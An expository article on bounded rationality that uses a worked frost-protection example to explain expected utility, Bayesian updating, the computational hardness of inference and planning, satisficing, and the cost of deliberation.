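# Bounded rationality and the limits of cooperation and knowledge merging among agents

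## The ideal decision maker and the real one

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents make decisions when their computation, time, memory and knowledge are finite. An agent here is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist, introduced the term in the 1950s to argue against economic theory's perfectly rational decision maker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers work in economics, psychology, biology, computer science and philosophy.

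Bounded agents are usually contrasted with the ideal Bayesian agent, which assigns a probability to everything that matters to its choice, updates those probabilities correctly on new evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected utility, all without using any resources. A bounded agent can fall short at any of these steps. Other agents add to its difficulties because it must also predict them, and it can use their knowledge only if someone does the work of combining it.

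### One decision in numbers

A fruit grower has to decide at dusk whether to cover the trees. Two states of the world matter, frost and no frost. Covering the trees costs 30 in labour whatever the weather, and frost on uncovered trees destroys 100 worth of fruit. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent, and here we can use the grower's loss with a minus sign.

| | Frost | No frost |
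|---|---|---|
| Cover | −30 | −30 |
| Leave uncovered | −100 | 0 |

The grower estimates from past years that the probability of frost is 0.2. This is the prior, the probability the grower assigns before seeing any evidence from tonight. The expected utility of an action is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Leaving the trees uncovered has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−100) + 0.8 × 0 = −20, and covering them has one of −30, so the grower should leave them uncovered.

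Then a frost alarm sounds. It goes off on 80 per cent of the nights that turn frosty and on 20 per cent of the others. These two figures are the likelihoods: the probability of the observation under each state. Bayes' rule combines them with the prior to give the posterior, the probability of frost now that the alarm has sounded:

P(frost | alarm) = P(alarm | frost) × P(frost) / P(alarm) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

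Leaving the trees uncovered now has an expected utility of −50, compared with −30 for covering them, so the decision changes to covering them. When the alarm is silent, the same rule gives a posterior of about 0.06, and the trees stay uncovered. A grower who uses the alarm this way loses an average of 13.6 a night instead of 20, so the ideal agent would pay at most 6.4 a night for it.

The alarm moved the grower's probabilities for frost and no frost from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5). A common measure of the gap between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. For distributions p and q over the same outcomes x, with ln the natural logarithm,

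D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

With the posterior as p and the prior as q, the sum is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8), or about 0.223. Swapping them gives 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.193. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise, but it is not a distance in the everyday sense because it depends on their order. It is infinite if an outcome has zero probability under q but positive probability under p. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, a grower whose prior for frost was exactly zero would still have a posterior of zero after any number of alarms.

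### What the ideal agent has

The grower's problem was easy because the table was already given. Such a table assumes that the agent has a list of every relevant possibility, a probability for each, and a utility for each outcome, and that computation takes no time or other resources.

The case for maximising expected utility applies even to agents who never calculate it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions, then some assignment of utilities exists for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. One condition is that the agent can rank any two gambles and its rankings never form a cycle. Another, independence, is that an agent who prefers gamble P to gamble Q also prefers a lottery with some chance of P to the same lottery with Q in its place. A third, continuity, rules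 out outcomes infinitely better than others. Not everyone accepts these conditions as requirements of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the demand that every pair of options be comparable more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality.

The strangest assumption is that computation is free. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the Bayesian theory, illustrated the problem with a bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, and the ideal agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows everything that follows from what it knows, so it assigns probability 1 to the right digit. A real bettor would have to compute the digit to do the same, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would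 lead to paradox. The frost alarm avoids this problem because the theory does account for the cost of an observation, though not for the cost of working out what the observation implies.

Even keeping one's beliefs free of contradiction can take a great deal of computation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of an agent with 140 logically independent beliefs. There are 2¹⁴⁰ ways of marking 140 statements true or false, or about 1.4 × 10⁴². (The encyclopedia describes this number as a count of pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.) Checking every combination would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. That estimate assumes a speed of about 2 × 10²⁴ combinations a second; at 10¹⁸ a second, the check would take about 44 million billion years.

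### Simon's replacement

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing "economic man", the economists' ideal chooser, with an agent whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. Economists already treated an agent's surroundings as fixed constraints on its choice, and Simon argued that some constraints lie inside the agent. An animal's capacity to calculate limits what it can do, just as its top running speed does, so both limits belong in the description of its problem.

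Simon also claimed that there was a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform the classical calculations in choices of any complexity. This did not prove that people do not perform them, and Simon granted that the unconscious might be a better decision maker than the conscious mind. But it shifted the burden of proof to defenders of the classical model. In Simon's own model, the agent looks for an outcome that is good enough, a procedure later known as satisficing.

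The phrase "limited rationality" covers several different shortages, which call for different remedies. In chess, the only shortage is of computation, because both players can see the whole board and know every rule. Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a game, eight by each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, or about 32 options per move. By searching only for clearly winning positions, he cut the lines examined in two test positions to fewer than 100 each. Two positions are a small sample, and the number of lines examined does not measure how good the chosen moves were.

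Limited time constrains a decision maker separately from limited computing power. Simon's house seller receives offers one after another and may have to accept or reject each before the next arrives. A faster brain would not help, because comparing two prices takes almost no computation and the seller still could not see all the offers before choosing.

The orchard example can also illustrate a shortage of knowledge. If covers left on damp trees spread mould and the grower has never heard of this, the entry of −30 for covering is wrong. Neither faster calculation nor more time to decide will correct it, because mould is not among the outcomes the grower is considering. Simon remarked that the classical scheme has no room for "unanticipated consequences".

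Memory also limits real decision makers. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller estimated that human short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work cited by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests it may hold as few as four.

### Standards, descriptions and advice

Simon left open whether the new model described how people choose or how they should choose. Work on decisions has often confused the two, and the usual distinction between "is" and "ought" does not fully separate them. Bell, Raiffa and Tversky added a third category in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988). A descriptive theory explains or predicts what people do. A normative theory sets the standard for judging a decision. A prescriptive theory gives advice that real people can follow, as opposed to what the chapter calls "imaginary, idealized, super-rational people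 without psyches".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with arithmetic. The normative standard is a set of axioms for the natural numbers, which determine what counts as a right answer. These axioms don't describe how a child who adds badly thinks, and no one would teach the child by presenting them. A good curriculum depends on both the axioms and facts about children.

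In the orchard, expected utility is the normative standard. A descriptive theory might predict that growers come to ignore the alarm, since half of its warnings are false. A prescriptive theory might offer the rule "cover the trees when the alarm sounds". With the numbers above, this rule leads to the same choices as the ideal agent's and spares the grower the arithmetic. But the rule fails in a month when only one night in twenty brings frost. The posterior probability of frost after an alarm is then about 0.17, below the 0.3 at which covering becomes worthwhile, so a grower who follows the rule covers the trees unnecessarily on most nights when the alarm sounds.

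There is disagreement about whether the ideal agent should be the standard. Its defenders compare it to the frictionless plane of introductory physics, a simple case to master before adding complications. Critics reply that physicists go on to add friction, while many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. The comparison holds up best when the ideal is used to measure how far real choices fall short. For example, someone can say that a grower who ignores the alarm loses 6.4 a night only by comparing that choice with the ideal one.

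### Hard problems and easy instances

Chess and Cherniak's beliefs both involve enormous numbers of possibilities, but that alone does not make a problem hard. A dictionary has many words, but finding one takes seconds. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies the resources that computation needs, looks at how the number of steps grows with the size n of the input. Theorists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, and one that takes 2ⁿ needs more than 10³⁰.

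In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can easily check a proposed group by looking up each of its 44,850 pairs. But even a thousand users can form more than 10²⁶³ groups of 300, and Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find the right one that is significantly faster than trying them all.

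NP is the class of yes-or-no problems, like this one, where a solution showing that the answer is "yes" can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it, so a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for all of NP. An NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. Cherniak's task, deciding whether a set of statements in simple true-or-false logic can all be true together, is NP-complete. Whether any fast method exists for NP-complete problems is the open question of P versus NP. Few experts expect one to exist, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that none does at 96 per cent.

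PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a program could play through all 10²⁴ of Simon's chess sequences one at a time, storing little more than the current sequence of sixteen moves. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in this class, which includes all of NP. Many of them concern contests in which one side needs a good answer to every possible reply. There is usually no short proof that such a strategy wins, because the strategy must cover all the replies.

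NEXP extends NP in another way, to problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and may take exponentially many steps to check. For example, a plan that specifies an action after every possible sequence of thirty yes-or-no observations has over a billion entries for the last step alone. The NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and mathematicians have proved that no fast general method can solve them, whether or not P equals NP.

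These labels describe the worst case of the general problem, the input of each size that takes the most computation, and an agent may never meet it. In the friendship problem, every member of the group needs at least 299 friends. If fewer than 300 users have that many, one pass through the data is enough to show that the answer is no. Jigsaws also vary in difficulty, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. An obvious pattern on the pieces can make a puzzle easy, but without one the solver may have to search through them all. Fortnow allows that existing programs may work perfectly well on the problems people care about even if P and NP differ.

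An algorithm can also be faster in theory without helping in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the long-standing conjecture that any method for 3-SAT, a basic NP-complete logic problem, needs a number of steps exponential in the number of variables. The new algorithm beats that bound for large enough inputs. But the computer scientist Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to trying every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That includes every input that any computer could store, so a bounded agent gains nothing from the algorithm. A hardness result is a reason to stop looking for a method that is always exact and always fast, but how much it affects a particular agent depends on the instances the agent meets and how much error it can tolerate.

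These tools let us study how limited resources affect both single agents and groups. A single bounded agent needs to know what to do when it cannot compute the ideal choice. When other agents' behaviour affects its results, it also needs to know how many of them it can coordinate with before the effort of keeping track of them exceeds the benefit. When each agent holds only part of the relevant knowledge, the question is when they can merge it into a single body of beliefs with the resources they have.

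## Why exact Bayesian decisions are out of reach

The frost decision depended on a single unknown. Suppose the grower also wants to allow for cloud, wind, soil moisture and other conditions, and records each as a yes or a no. An ideal Bayesian agent then needs a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of answers. With n such variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. The distribution takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the last one follows from the rest. Ten variables take 1,023 numbers, and thirty take 1,073,741,823.

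### Small models, hard questions

Most variables depend directly on only a few others, and a belief network (or Bayesian network) takes advantage of this. In the definition that Pearl gives in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, each node of the network is a variable, arrows mark direct dependencies, and conditional probabilities give their strengths. The variables with arrows into a node are its parents, and the arrows never form a loop. The probability of a full combination of values is then a product with one factor per variable:

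P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs one number for each of the eight combinations of the parents' values. A network of n yes-or-no variables with at most three parents each therefore needs at most 8n numbers, or 240 for thirty variables.

That solves the storage problem, but the agent still has to do inference, which means computing the probability of one variable given the observed values of others. To find the probability of frost after an alarm in a network of thirty variables, the direct method adds up the products for all 2²⁸ (about 268 million) combinations of the other variables, once for frost and once for no frost. Better methods rearrange the sums to avoid repeated work, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, so no method is fast on every network unless P = NP.

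Exact inference in a belief network is hard because, as Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, the network can encode the problem of whether a set of true-or-false statements can all be true together. Suppose the statements concern thirty basic facts, each made true or false by a fair coin flip. Each statement gets a node that is true exactly when the coin flips make the statement true. A chain of "and" nodes then combines these, so that the last node is true only if every statement is. If no statement mentions more than three facts, no node needs more than three parents. Each outcome of the thirty flips has probability 2⁻³⁰, so the probability that the last node is true is the number of ways to satisfy all the statements, divided by 2³⁰. It is zero if the statements contradict one another and at least 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, if they don't. Computing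 this probability exactly therefore gives the number of ways to satisfy the statements, and counting solutions is probably much harder than finding one.

A grower only needs to know whether the probability of frost is above 0.3, the level at which covering the trees becomes worthwhile, and a rough estimate will usually show that without nine decimal places. *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) reports that the hardness result led researchers to turn to approximation for this reason, and also to heuristics and the study of average cases.

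Approximation is easy when the agent has observed nothing. A computer can simulate many nights, drawing a value for each variable, parents first, and use the share of nights with frost as its estimate. With 2,000 nights, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true probability at least 95 per cent of the time, however large the network is.

This method works poorly once the agent has made observations, because the computer has to discard every simulated night that disagrees with what the agent saw. If the observation had a probability of one in a billion, the computer discards about a billion nights for each one it keeps. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard, so a cleverer method can't solve the problem in general. An agent can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 by always answering 0.5, but guaranteeing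 any smaller fixed error is already hard. According to Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, this result holds even with only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable.

A small addition to the coin network shows why such a crude question can be so hard. The new parts are a switch (another fair coin), seven spare coins, and a node E. E is true if the switch is heads and all the statements are true, or if the switch is tails and the thirty original coins and seven spares all land heads. The agent learns that E is true and wants the probability that the switch is heads. If the statements contradict one another, that probability is 0. If they are consistent, the first case is at least 2⁷ = 128 times as likely as the second, so the probability is at least 128/129, or about 0.992. An estimate that is off by as much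 as 0.49 is therefore enough to tell whether the statements are consistent.

Many cognitive scientists model perception and reasoning as Bayesian inference. When critics object that this inference is intractable, these scientists reply that the brain approximates it. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) examines this reply for a common component of such models, the search for the most probable explanation. The task is to label each hypothesis true or false so that the combined assignment is as probable as possible given the observations. Finding the most probable assignment is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest. For any fixed q between 0 and 1, even finding an assignment with a probability of at least q is NP-hard.

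Kwisthout and colleagues allow that brains approximate, but they argue that if an approximate method runs quickly and does well in tests, it must be doing so on some restricted range of inputs, and that a modeller who relies on the method should specify that range.

### Planning ahead and answering in time

Over a season, the grower's decisions affect later ones, because covers wear out and a crew that works tonight is tired tomorrow. The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the agent's action together determine the probability of each possible next state. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed that the difficulty of finding the best plan depends on what the agent can see. If the agent always sees the state, there are fast methods, such as working backwards from the last step. If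 it sees nothing, the problem is NP-complete. If it sees only part of the state, or sees it unreliably, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

Planning can be harder with partial information than with none or with full information. An agent that sees nothing only needs a list of actions, so a plan for ten nights has ten entries. An agent that receives a yes-or-no signal between one night and the next can respond to every possible history of signals, so its plan can have 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 entries. An agent that sees the full state can ignore the history, so with ten possible states, 100 entries cover all ten nights. Extra signals never make the best plan worse, since the agent can ignore them, but they make it harder to find.

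Doing the hard thinking in winter and just looking up the answers in spring would most likely not work for the grower either. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that even after unlimited preparation, an agent with modest time and memory probably could not carry out the best plan. Finding the best small plan is somewhat easier. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places that problem in a class below PSPACE, but it is still at least NP-hard, as is calculating the expected reward of a small plan the agent already has. Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that for processes with no last step, no algorithm can even decide in every case whether a good enough plan exists (cited in *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*).

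Hazła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) point out in *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* that the 1987 result applies only to exactly optimal plans. Their own hardness result, on inferring the truth from other people's opinions, also covers approximate answers. Planning is even harder when several agents see different things.

The world also changes while the agent calculates. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes several ways delay can do harm. In an urgent problem, every moment of delay does some harm. With a deadline, delay does little or no harm until the cut-off and a great deal after it, and the agent often doesn't know when the deadline is.

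Frost is an uncertain deadline. Suppose the alarm has sounded, so the probability of frost is 0.5, and an hour's calculation would tell the grower for certain whether frost is coming. Covering the trees now costs 30. If frost is coming, let q be the probability that it strikes before the hour is up. The expected loss from waiting is

0.5 × [100q + 30(1 − q)] = 15 + 35q

Waiting is better only if q is below 3/7, or about 0.43. If frost is sure to strike within the hour, waiting loses 50, the same as never covering the trees, so even a perfectly accurate answer is worth nothing.

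*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013) describes a medical program called Protos that made this trade-off. Protos used doctors' estimates of how much each second of delay raised the risk of death. It computed an upper and a lower bound on the probability of a life-threatening breathing disorder, and narrowed them until the expected benefit of further computing no longer outweighed the harm of delay. In an urgent case, it stopped after 20 seconds and advised against a dangerous ventilation treatment. When Horvitz and Rutledge made the same case less urgent, it ran for 40 seconds, until the upper bound fell below the threshold for treatment and further calculation could not have changed the advice. In the urgent case, the complete calculation, finished afterwards, supported the same advice, but Horvitz and Rutledge warn that this does not always happen.

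Delay can also change the threshold, so a slow agent's answer may be out of date by the time it finishes computing. If covering the trees late saves only 60 of the 100, the grower should cover them only when the probability of frost is above 30/60 = 0.5, not 0.3.

### Worlds too large to list

Savage, whose axioms are the usual foundation for Bayesian decision theory, did not think people could apply it to everything. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, the first would require a person to choose one plan for a whole life, with every contingency settled in advance. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son, quotes Savage as saying that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" this way, or to play chess. Savage meant the theory for what he called small worlds. Binmore explains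 in *Making decisions in large worlds* that a world is small if it is always feasible to look before leaping. Savage called treating all worlds as small "ridiculous" and "preposterous".

Savage's axioms apply to an agent that can rank every possible act, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states, whether or not anyone could perform it. Even a modest world has a very large number of acts. With three outcomes, two states give only nine acts, but ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 states and therefore 3¹⁰²⁴ acts, which is more than 10⁴⁸⁸.

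So real agents work with small models, and a small model can be consistent and still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the grower's model leaves out a mould that spreads under covers when the trees are damp. The mould costs a further 60, and the trees are damp on half of all nights, regardless of the coming weather. Covering therefore costs 60 on average, not 30. After an alarm, the grower covers the trees, expecting to lose 30 instead of 50, when leaving them uncovered would have been better.

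One response is to keep adding variables, starting with dampness, until the model covers every source of uncertainty. In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) criticise the view that being rational means having a prior over such a "Grand State Space", partly because it demands too little. A grower who was certain of frost every night in July could have a consistent prior, and the theory doesn't explain how to arrive at a better one.

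Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, asks instead what an agent can achieve by searching among small models while holding only two at a time. The agent forecasts with its current model. At each step it picks an alternative at random, with a positive chance for every model on its list. For each of the two models, it multiplies the prior probability by the probability that the model gave to all the data so far, then keeps the model with the higher product. The agent can skip the sum over all the models, which is the part of Bayes' rule that takes the most computation, because that sum is the same for both.

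Laskey proves that the agent's forecasts eventually match those of the correct model if the list of models is finite and includes the correct one, and the search keeps returning to every model. They also approach the forecasts of an ideal agent that averages over the whole list. If no model is correct, then under further assumptions the search settles on the model whose forecasts score best in the long run. The search can stay with a mediocre model for a long time and then jump to a very different one, which Laskey compares to the paradigm shifts that Thomas Kuhn described in science.

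To judge a newly chosen model, the agent has to remember every past observation and go back over them all. Laskey therefore also analyses an agent that compares two models only on data from a trial period. This agent never settles permanently on one model. Suppose the true chance of frost is always 0.2 and a rival model puts it at 0.5, with equal priors. In a five-night trial, the rival wins if frost comes at least twice, which happens 26 per cent of the time. In a twenty-night trial it needs at least seven frosts, and the chance drops to 9 per cent. Longer trials make the agent less likely to drop a good model, but they also delay the replacement of a bad one. Laskey notes that the full-memory version would be practical for a group of forecasters, where each forecaster tracks one model's record and the agent interviews them in turn.

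All of this assumes that an adequate model is on the list. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if it could take it into account in the decision at hand without first gathering evidence or reflecting. A grower who has never thought of mould has no view on whether it will appear, which is different from giving it probability zero, because that means being certain there will be none and being willing to bet on it. An agent can set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but it would be hard to say how bad that would be or what evidence would point to it.

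### Uncertainty about logic

Savage's bet on a remote digit of π involves yet another kind of ignorance, because the bettor doesn't know everything that follows from what they already know. The laws of probability require logically equivalent statements to have equal probability. But as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains, finding out which statements are equivalent takes computation, so a bounded agent's probabilities will break these laws.

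Breaking the rules of probability normally exposes an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a bettor has not computed a certain digit of a computable number. The bettor gives each of the ten possible values a probability of 0.1 and pays 10 for a ticket worth 100 if the digit is 3. If the digit is 7, the ticket could never have paid out, and someone who had computed the digit could keep selling the bettor such tickets. But 0.1 still seems a sensible probability for a person who has not computed it.

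The statistician I. J. Good accepted that a probability can change through thinking alone, without new evidence. In a 1967 reply to Savage, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more realistic theory that requires people to respect only the logical facts they know. More computing power would not remove the problem entirely because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sound theory that is rich enough, such as one that includes arithmetic.

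Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, in *Logical Induction* (2016), proposed a standard that a computer can meet. They treat the agent's probability for a statement as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. Prices change day by day as a separate process proves more theorems. The agent meets the standard if no trader using a fast strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. As a result, the price of every provable statement approaches 1. If no fast strategy can find a pattern in remote digits of π, the price of "this digit is 3" settles near 0.1 until the agent has time to compute the digit. *ARCHES* commends this approach for not treating the result of a fixed computation as a random event, as earlier models tended to do. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the theorems describe long-run behavior, so they are little help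 with a single bet that has to be made now.

### How hard are ordinary problems?

The hardness results describe the worst networks and decision processes that anyone could construct, so a critic might accept them all and still doubt that they matter for real problems. An actual orchard doesn't contain a logic puzzle made of coins. Horvitz and Rutledge tested Protos on medical networks of 37 and 81 variables, and acknowledged that existing exact methods could solve both faster than their own method could finish, although a full table over 81 yes-or-no variables would need more than 10²⁴ numbers. The objection doesn't apply to the limits of knowledge, because easy computation can't make up for a model that omits mould. It is a good objection to the computational results, and the best response is to find out what makes the easy networks easy.

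The difficulty of exact Bayesian inference depends largely on a measure called treewidth. To find the treewidth of a belief network, we treat its arrows as links without direction and also link any two parents that share a child. We then sort the variables into overlapping groups so that every linked pair appears together in some group. The groups must form a tree in which all the groups containing a given variable are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the groups are chosen to make that size as small as possible. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) recounts that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter introduced an exact method in 1988 that works through the tree one group at a time, passing a summary from each group to the next. For yes-or-no variables, its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network but roughly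 doubles with each extra unit of treewidth.

For example, suppose frost on each of thirty nights depends directly only on the night before. The groups are then pairs of neighbouring nights, and the treewidth is 1. The method needs 29 tables of four entries each, instead of one table with about a billion entries.

Network designers often limit the number of parents each variable has to keep treewidth low, but this doesn't always work. For example, a network could model blight in 900 trees planted in a 30-by-30 square, where blight in each tree depends on its neighbours to the north and west. No variable has more than two parents, and 3,600 numbers are enough to describe the whole network. But its treewidth is 30, so the largest table has 2³¹ entries, more than two billion.

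Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, argued that low treewidth is also necessary for fast inference, meaning that no general method could be fast on networks of high treewidth. Their proof assumes the exponential-time hypothesis. The fast method for low treewidth doesn't depend on that assumption, and neither does the hardness of the general problem, since a fast method for all networks would imply P = NP.

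Inference can also be easy without low treewidth. Simulation works well when the observation is fairly common. The frost alarm sounds on 32 per cent of nights, so the computer needs to simulate about 6,250 nights to keep 2,000. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) shows that simulation can also work for rare observations if no variable comes close to being determined by its parents. The condition uses the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability that a value can have as the parents vary. For the alarm, this ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the coin network, it is infinite because some nodes are true with probability 0 or 1 depending on their parents. Huggins concludes that determinism hinders fast inference.

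Kwisthout adds that the number of observations must also be limited, or the problem is NP-hard again for any ratio above 1. Many weak observations can together give near certainty. If ten independent alarms of the same quality all sound, they multiply the odds of frost by 4¹⁰, which is more than a million.

An agent can check some of these conditions before it starts computing, and it can build its models to satisfy them. For instance, the orchard's owner could ignore some links between neighbouring trees to lower the network's treewidth, then quickly get an exact answer from the resulting network. How good that answer is depends on how much blight spreads along the ignored links.

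## What a bounded agent ought to do

If an agent cannot compute the best action, telling it to take that action is useless. Many philosophers also deny that such an agent is at fault for not taking it, on the principle that "ought" implies "can". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists use facts about cognitive limits only to show that a proposed standard is out of reach, while others change the standard to allow for those limits. Satisficing, type II rationality, bounded optimality and expected utility that accounts for the resources used to gather information all belong to the second approach. They differ in what the agent has to get right, and in whether a real agent could use them as advice.

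### Settling for good enough

An agent that satisfices looks at its options one at a time and takes the first that reaches a threshold, its aspiration level. For some problems no method works better, but Simon at first saw satisficing as a poor substitute for the ideal. He wrote that people satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

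Suppose that Simon's house seller gets offers that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and that waiting for each one costs 0.02. The seller needs a threshold a. If the seller has an offer of exactly a, the next one beats it with probability 1 − a, and then by (1 − a)/2 on average. The expected gain from another look is therefore (1 − a)²/2. At the best threshold, this gain equals the cost:

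(1 − a)²/2 = 0.02, so 1 − a = 0.2 and a = 0.8

One offer in five is above 0.8, so the seller sees five offers on average, at a total cost of 0.10. The accepted offer averages 0.90, so the seller nets 0.80 on average.

| Threshold | Average number of looks | Average accepted offer | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
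| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

An ideal agent would use the same threshold if each look used up some of its resources. A small error does little harm, but aiming much too high does a lot.

An agent can easily follow the advice to satisfice once it has a threshold, but the advice doesn't include one. We could calculate the threshold of 0.8 only because we knew the distribution of offers. If no buyer will pay more than 0.7, a seller who holds out for 0.8 never sells. The economist Reinhard Selten therefore let aspiration levels rise and fall with what turns out to be feasible. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), conclude that work on satisficing helped to describe real decision makers but never became a general theory of what they should do. Theorists could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they did not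 ask whether a different kind of agent would do better.

### Counting the cost of thinking

An agent can account for its own thinking as the seller accounted for the money paid for offers. In 1971 I. J. Good called ordinary maximisation type I rationality and proposed a type II, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". On this view, a calculation is an action like any other. Its value is the expected utility of what the agent would choose after calculating, minus that of what it would choose now, minus the deliberation cost.

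Suppose the earlier calculation, which tells the fruit grower for certain whether frost is coming, now always finishes before frost can strike. After an alarm, it cuts the average loss from 30 to 15, so it is worth 15 before subtracting its cost. On a night without an alarm, it is worth only about 4, because frost is unlikely. If the calculation costs 10, the grower should do it only after an alarm. A calculation that cannot change the grower's decision is worth nothing, even if it teaches the grower a lot about the weather.

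*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) gives an example with no uncertainty about the outside world. An agent can take 100 dollars, or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and 200 dollars if it isn't. As with Savage's digit of π, the ideal agent already knows whether the number is prime. If someone picked the number at random, the chance that it is prime is about 1 in 1,150, so a bounded agent should take the prize without checking. Testing first would save 100 dollars in one case out of 1,150, so the test is worth about 9 cents.

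Similar calculations apply to information. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the Bayesian lore that nobody should refuse free information, and that apparent exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996) makes a similar point about the economists' saying that nobody leaves a $20 bill on the pavement. If the bill is in one of hundreds of cracks, and finding the right crack means solving a complicated puzzle, it may be sensible to walk on.

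In 1964 the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt used the term "optimal imperfection" for the result of calculating until the cost of a little more calculation equals the expected gain from it. For example, suppose a grower's first guess at how many covers to buy loses 40 on average compared with the best number, each hour of calculation halves that loss, and an hour costs 6. The loss plus the cost of calculation is 40 with no calculation, 26 after one hour, 22 after two and 23 after three, so the grower should stop after two.

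### Deciding how long to decide

To arrive at two hours, the grower had to know how quickly calculation improves the guess and then work out when to stop. That is a second decision problem, and solving it also takes time. Conlisk writes P for the original problem and F for the step of adding the cost of solving it, which gives the endless series P, F(P), F(F(P)) and so on. Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act would lead to "fruitless and endless regression".

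The objection applies to anyone who assumes that a bounded agent picks the best way of deciding. The bounded agent replaced the ideal one because finding the best action takes too much computation. But finding the best procedure also takes computation, and an agent that can't find the best action has no obvious way to find the best procedure. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, add that finding the procedure is typically harder. The grower, for example, has two actions to choose from on a given night, but with ten calculations available, there are 9,864,101 ways to choose which to run and in what order.

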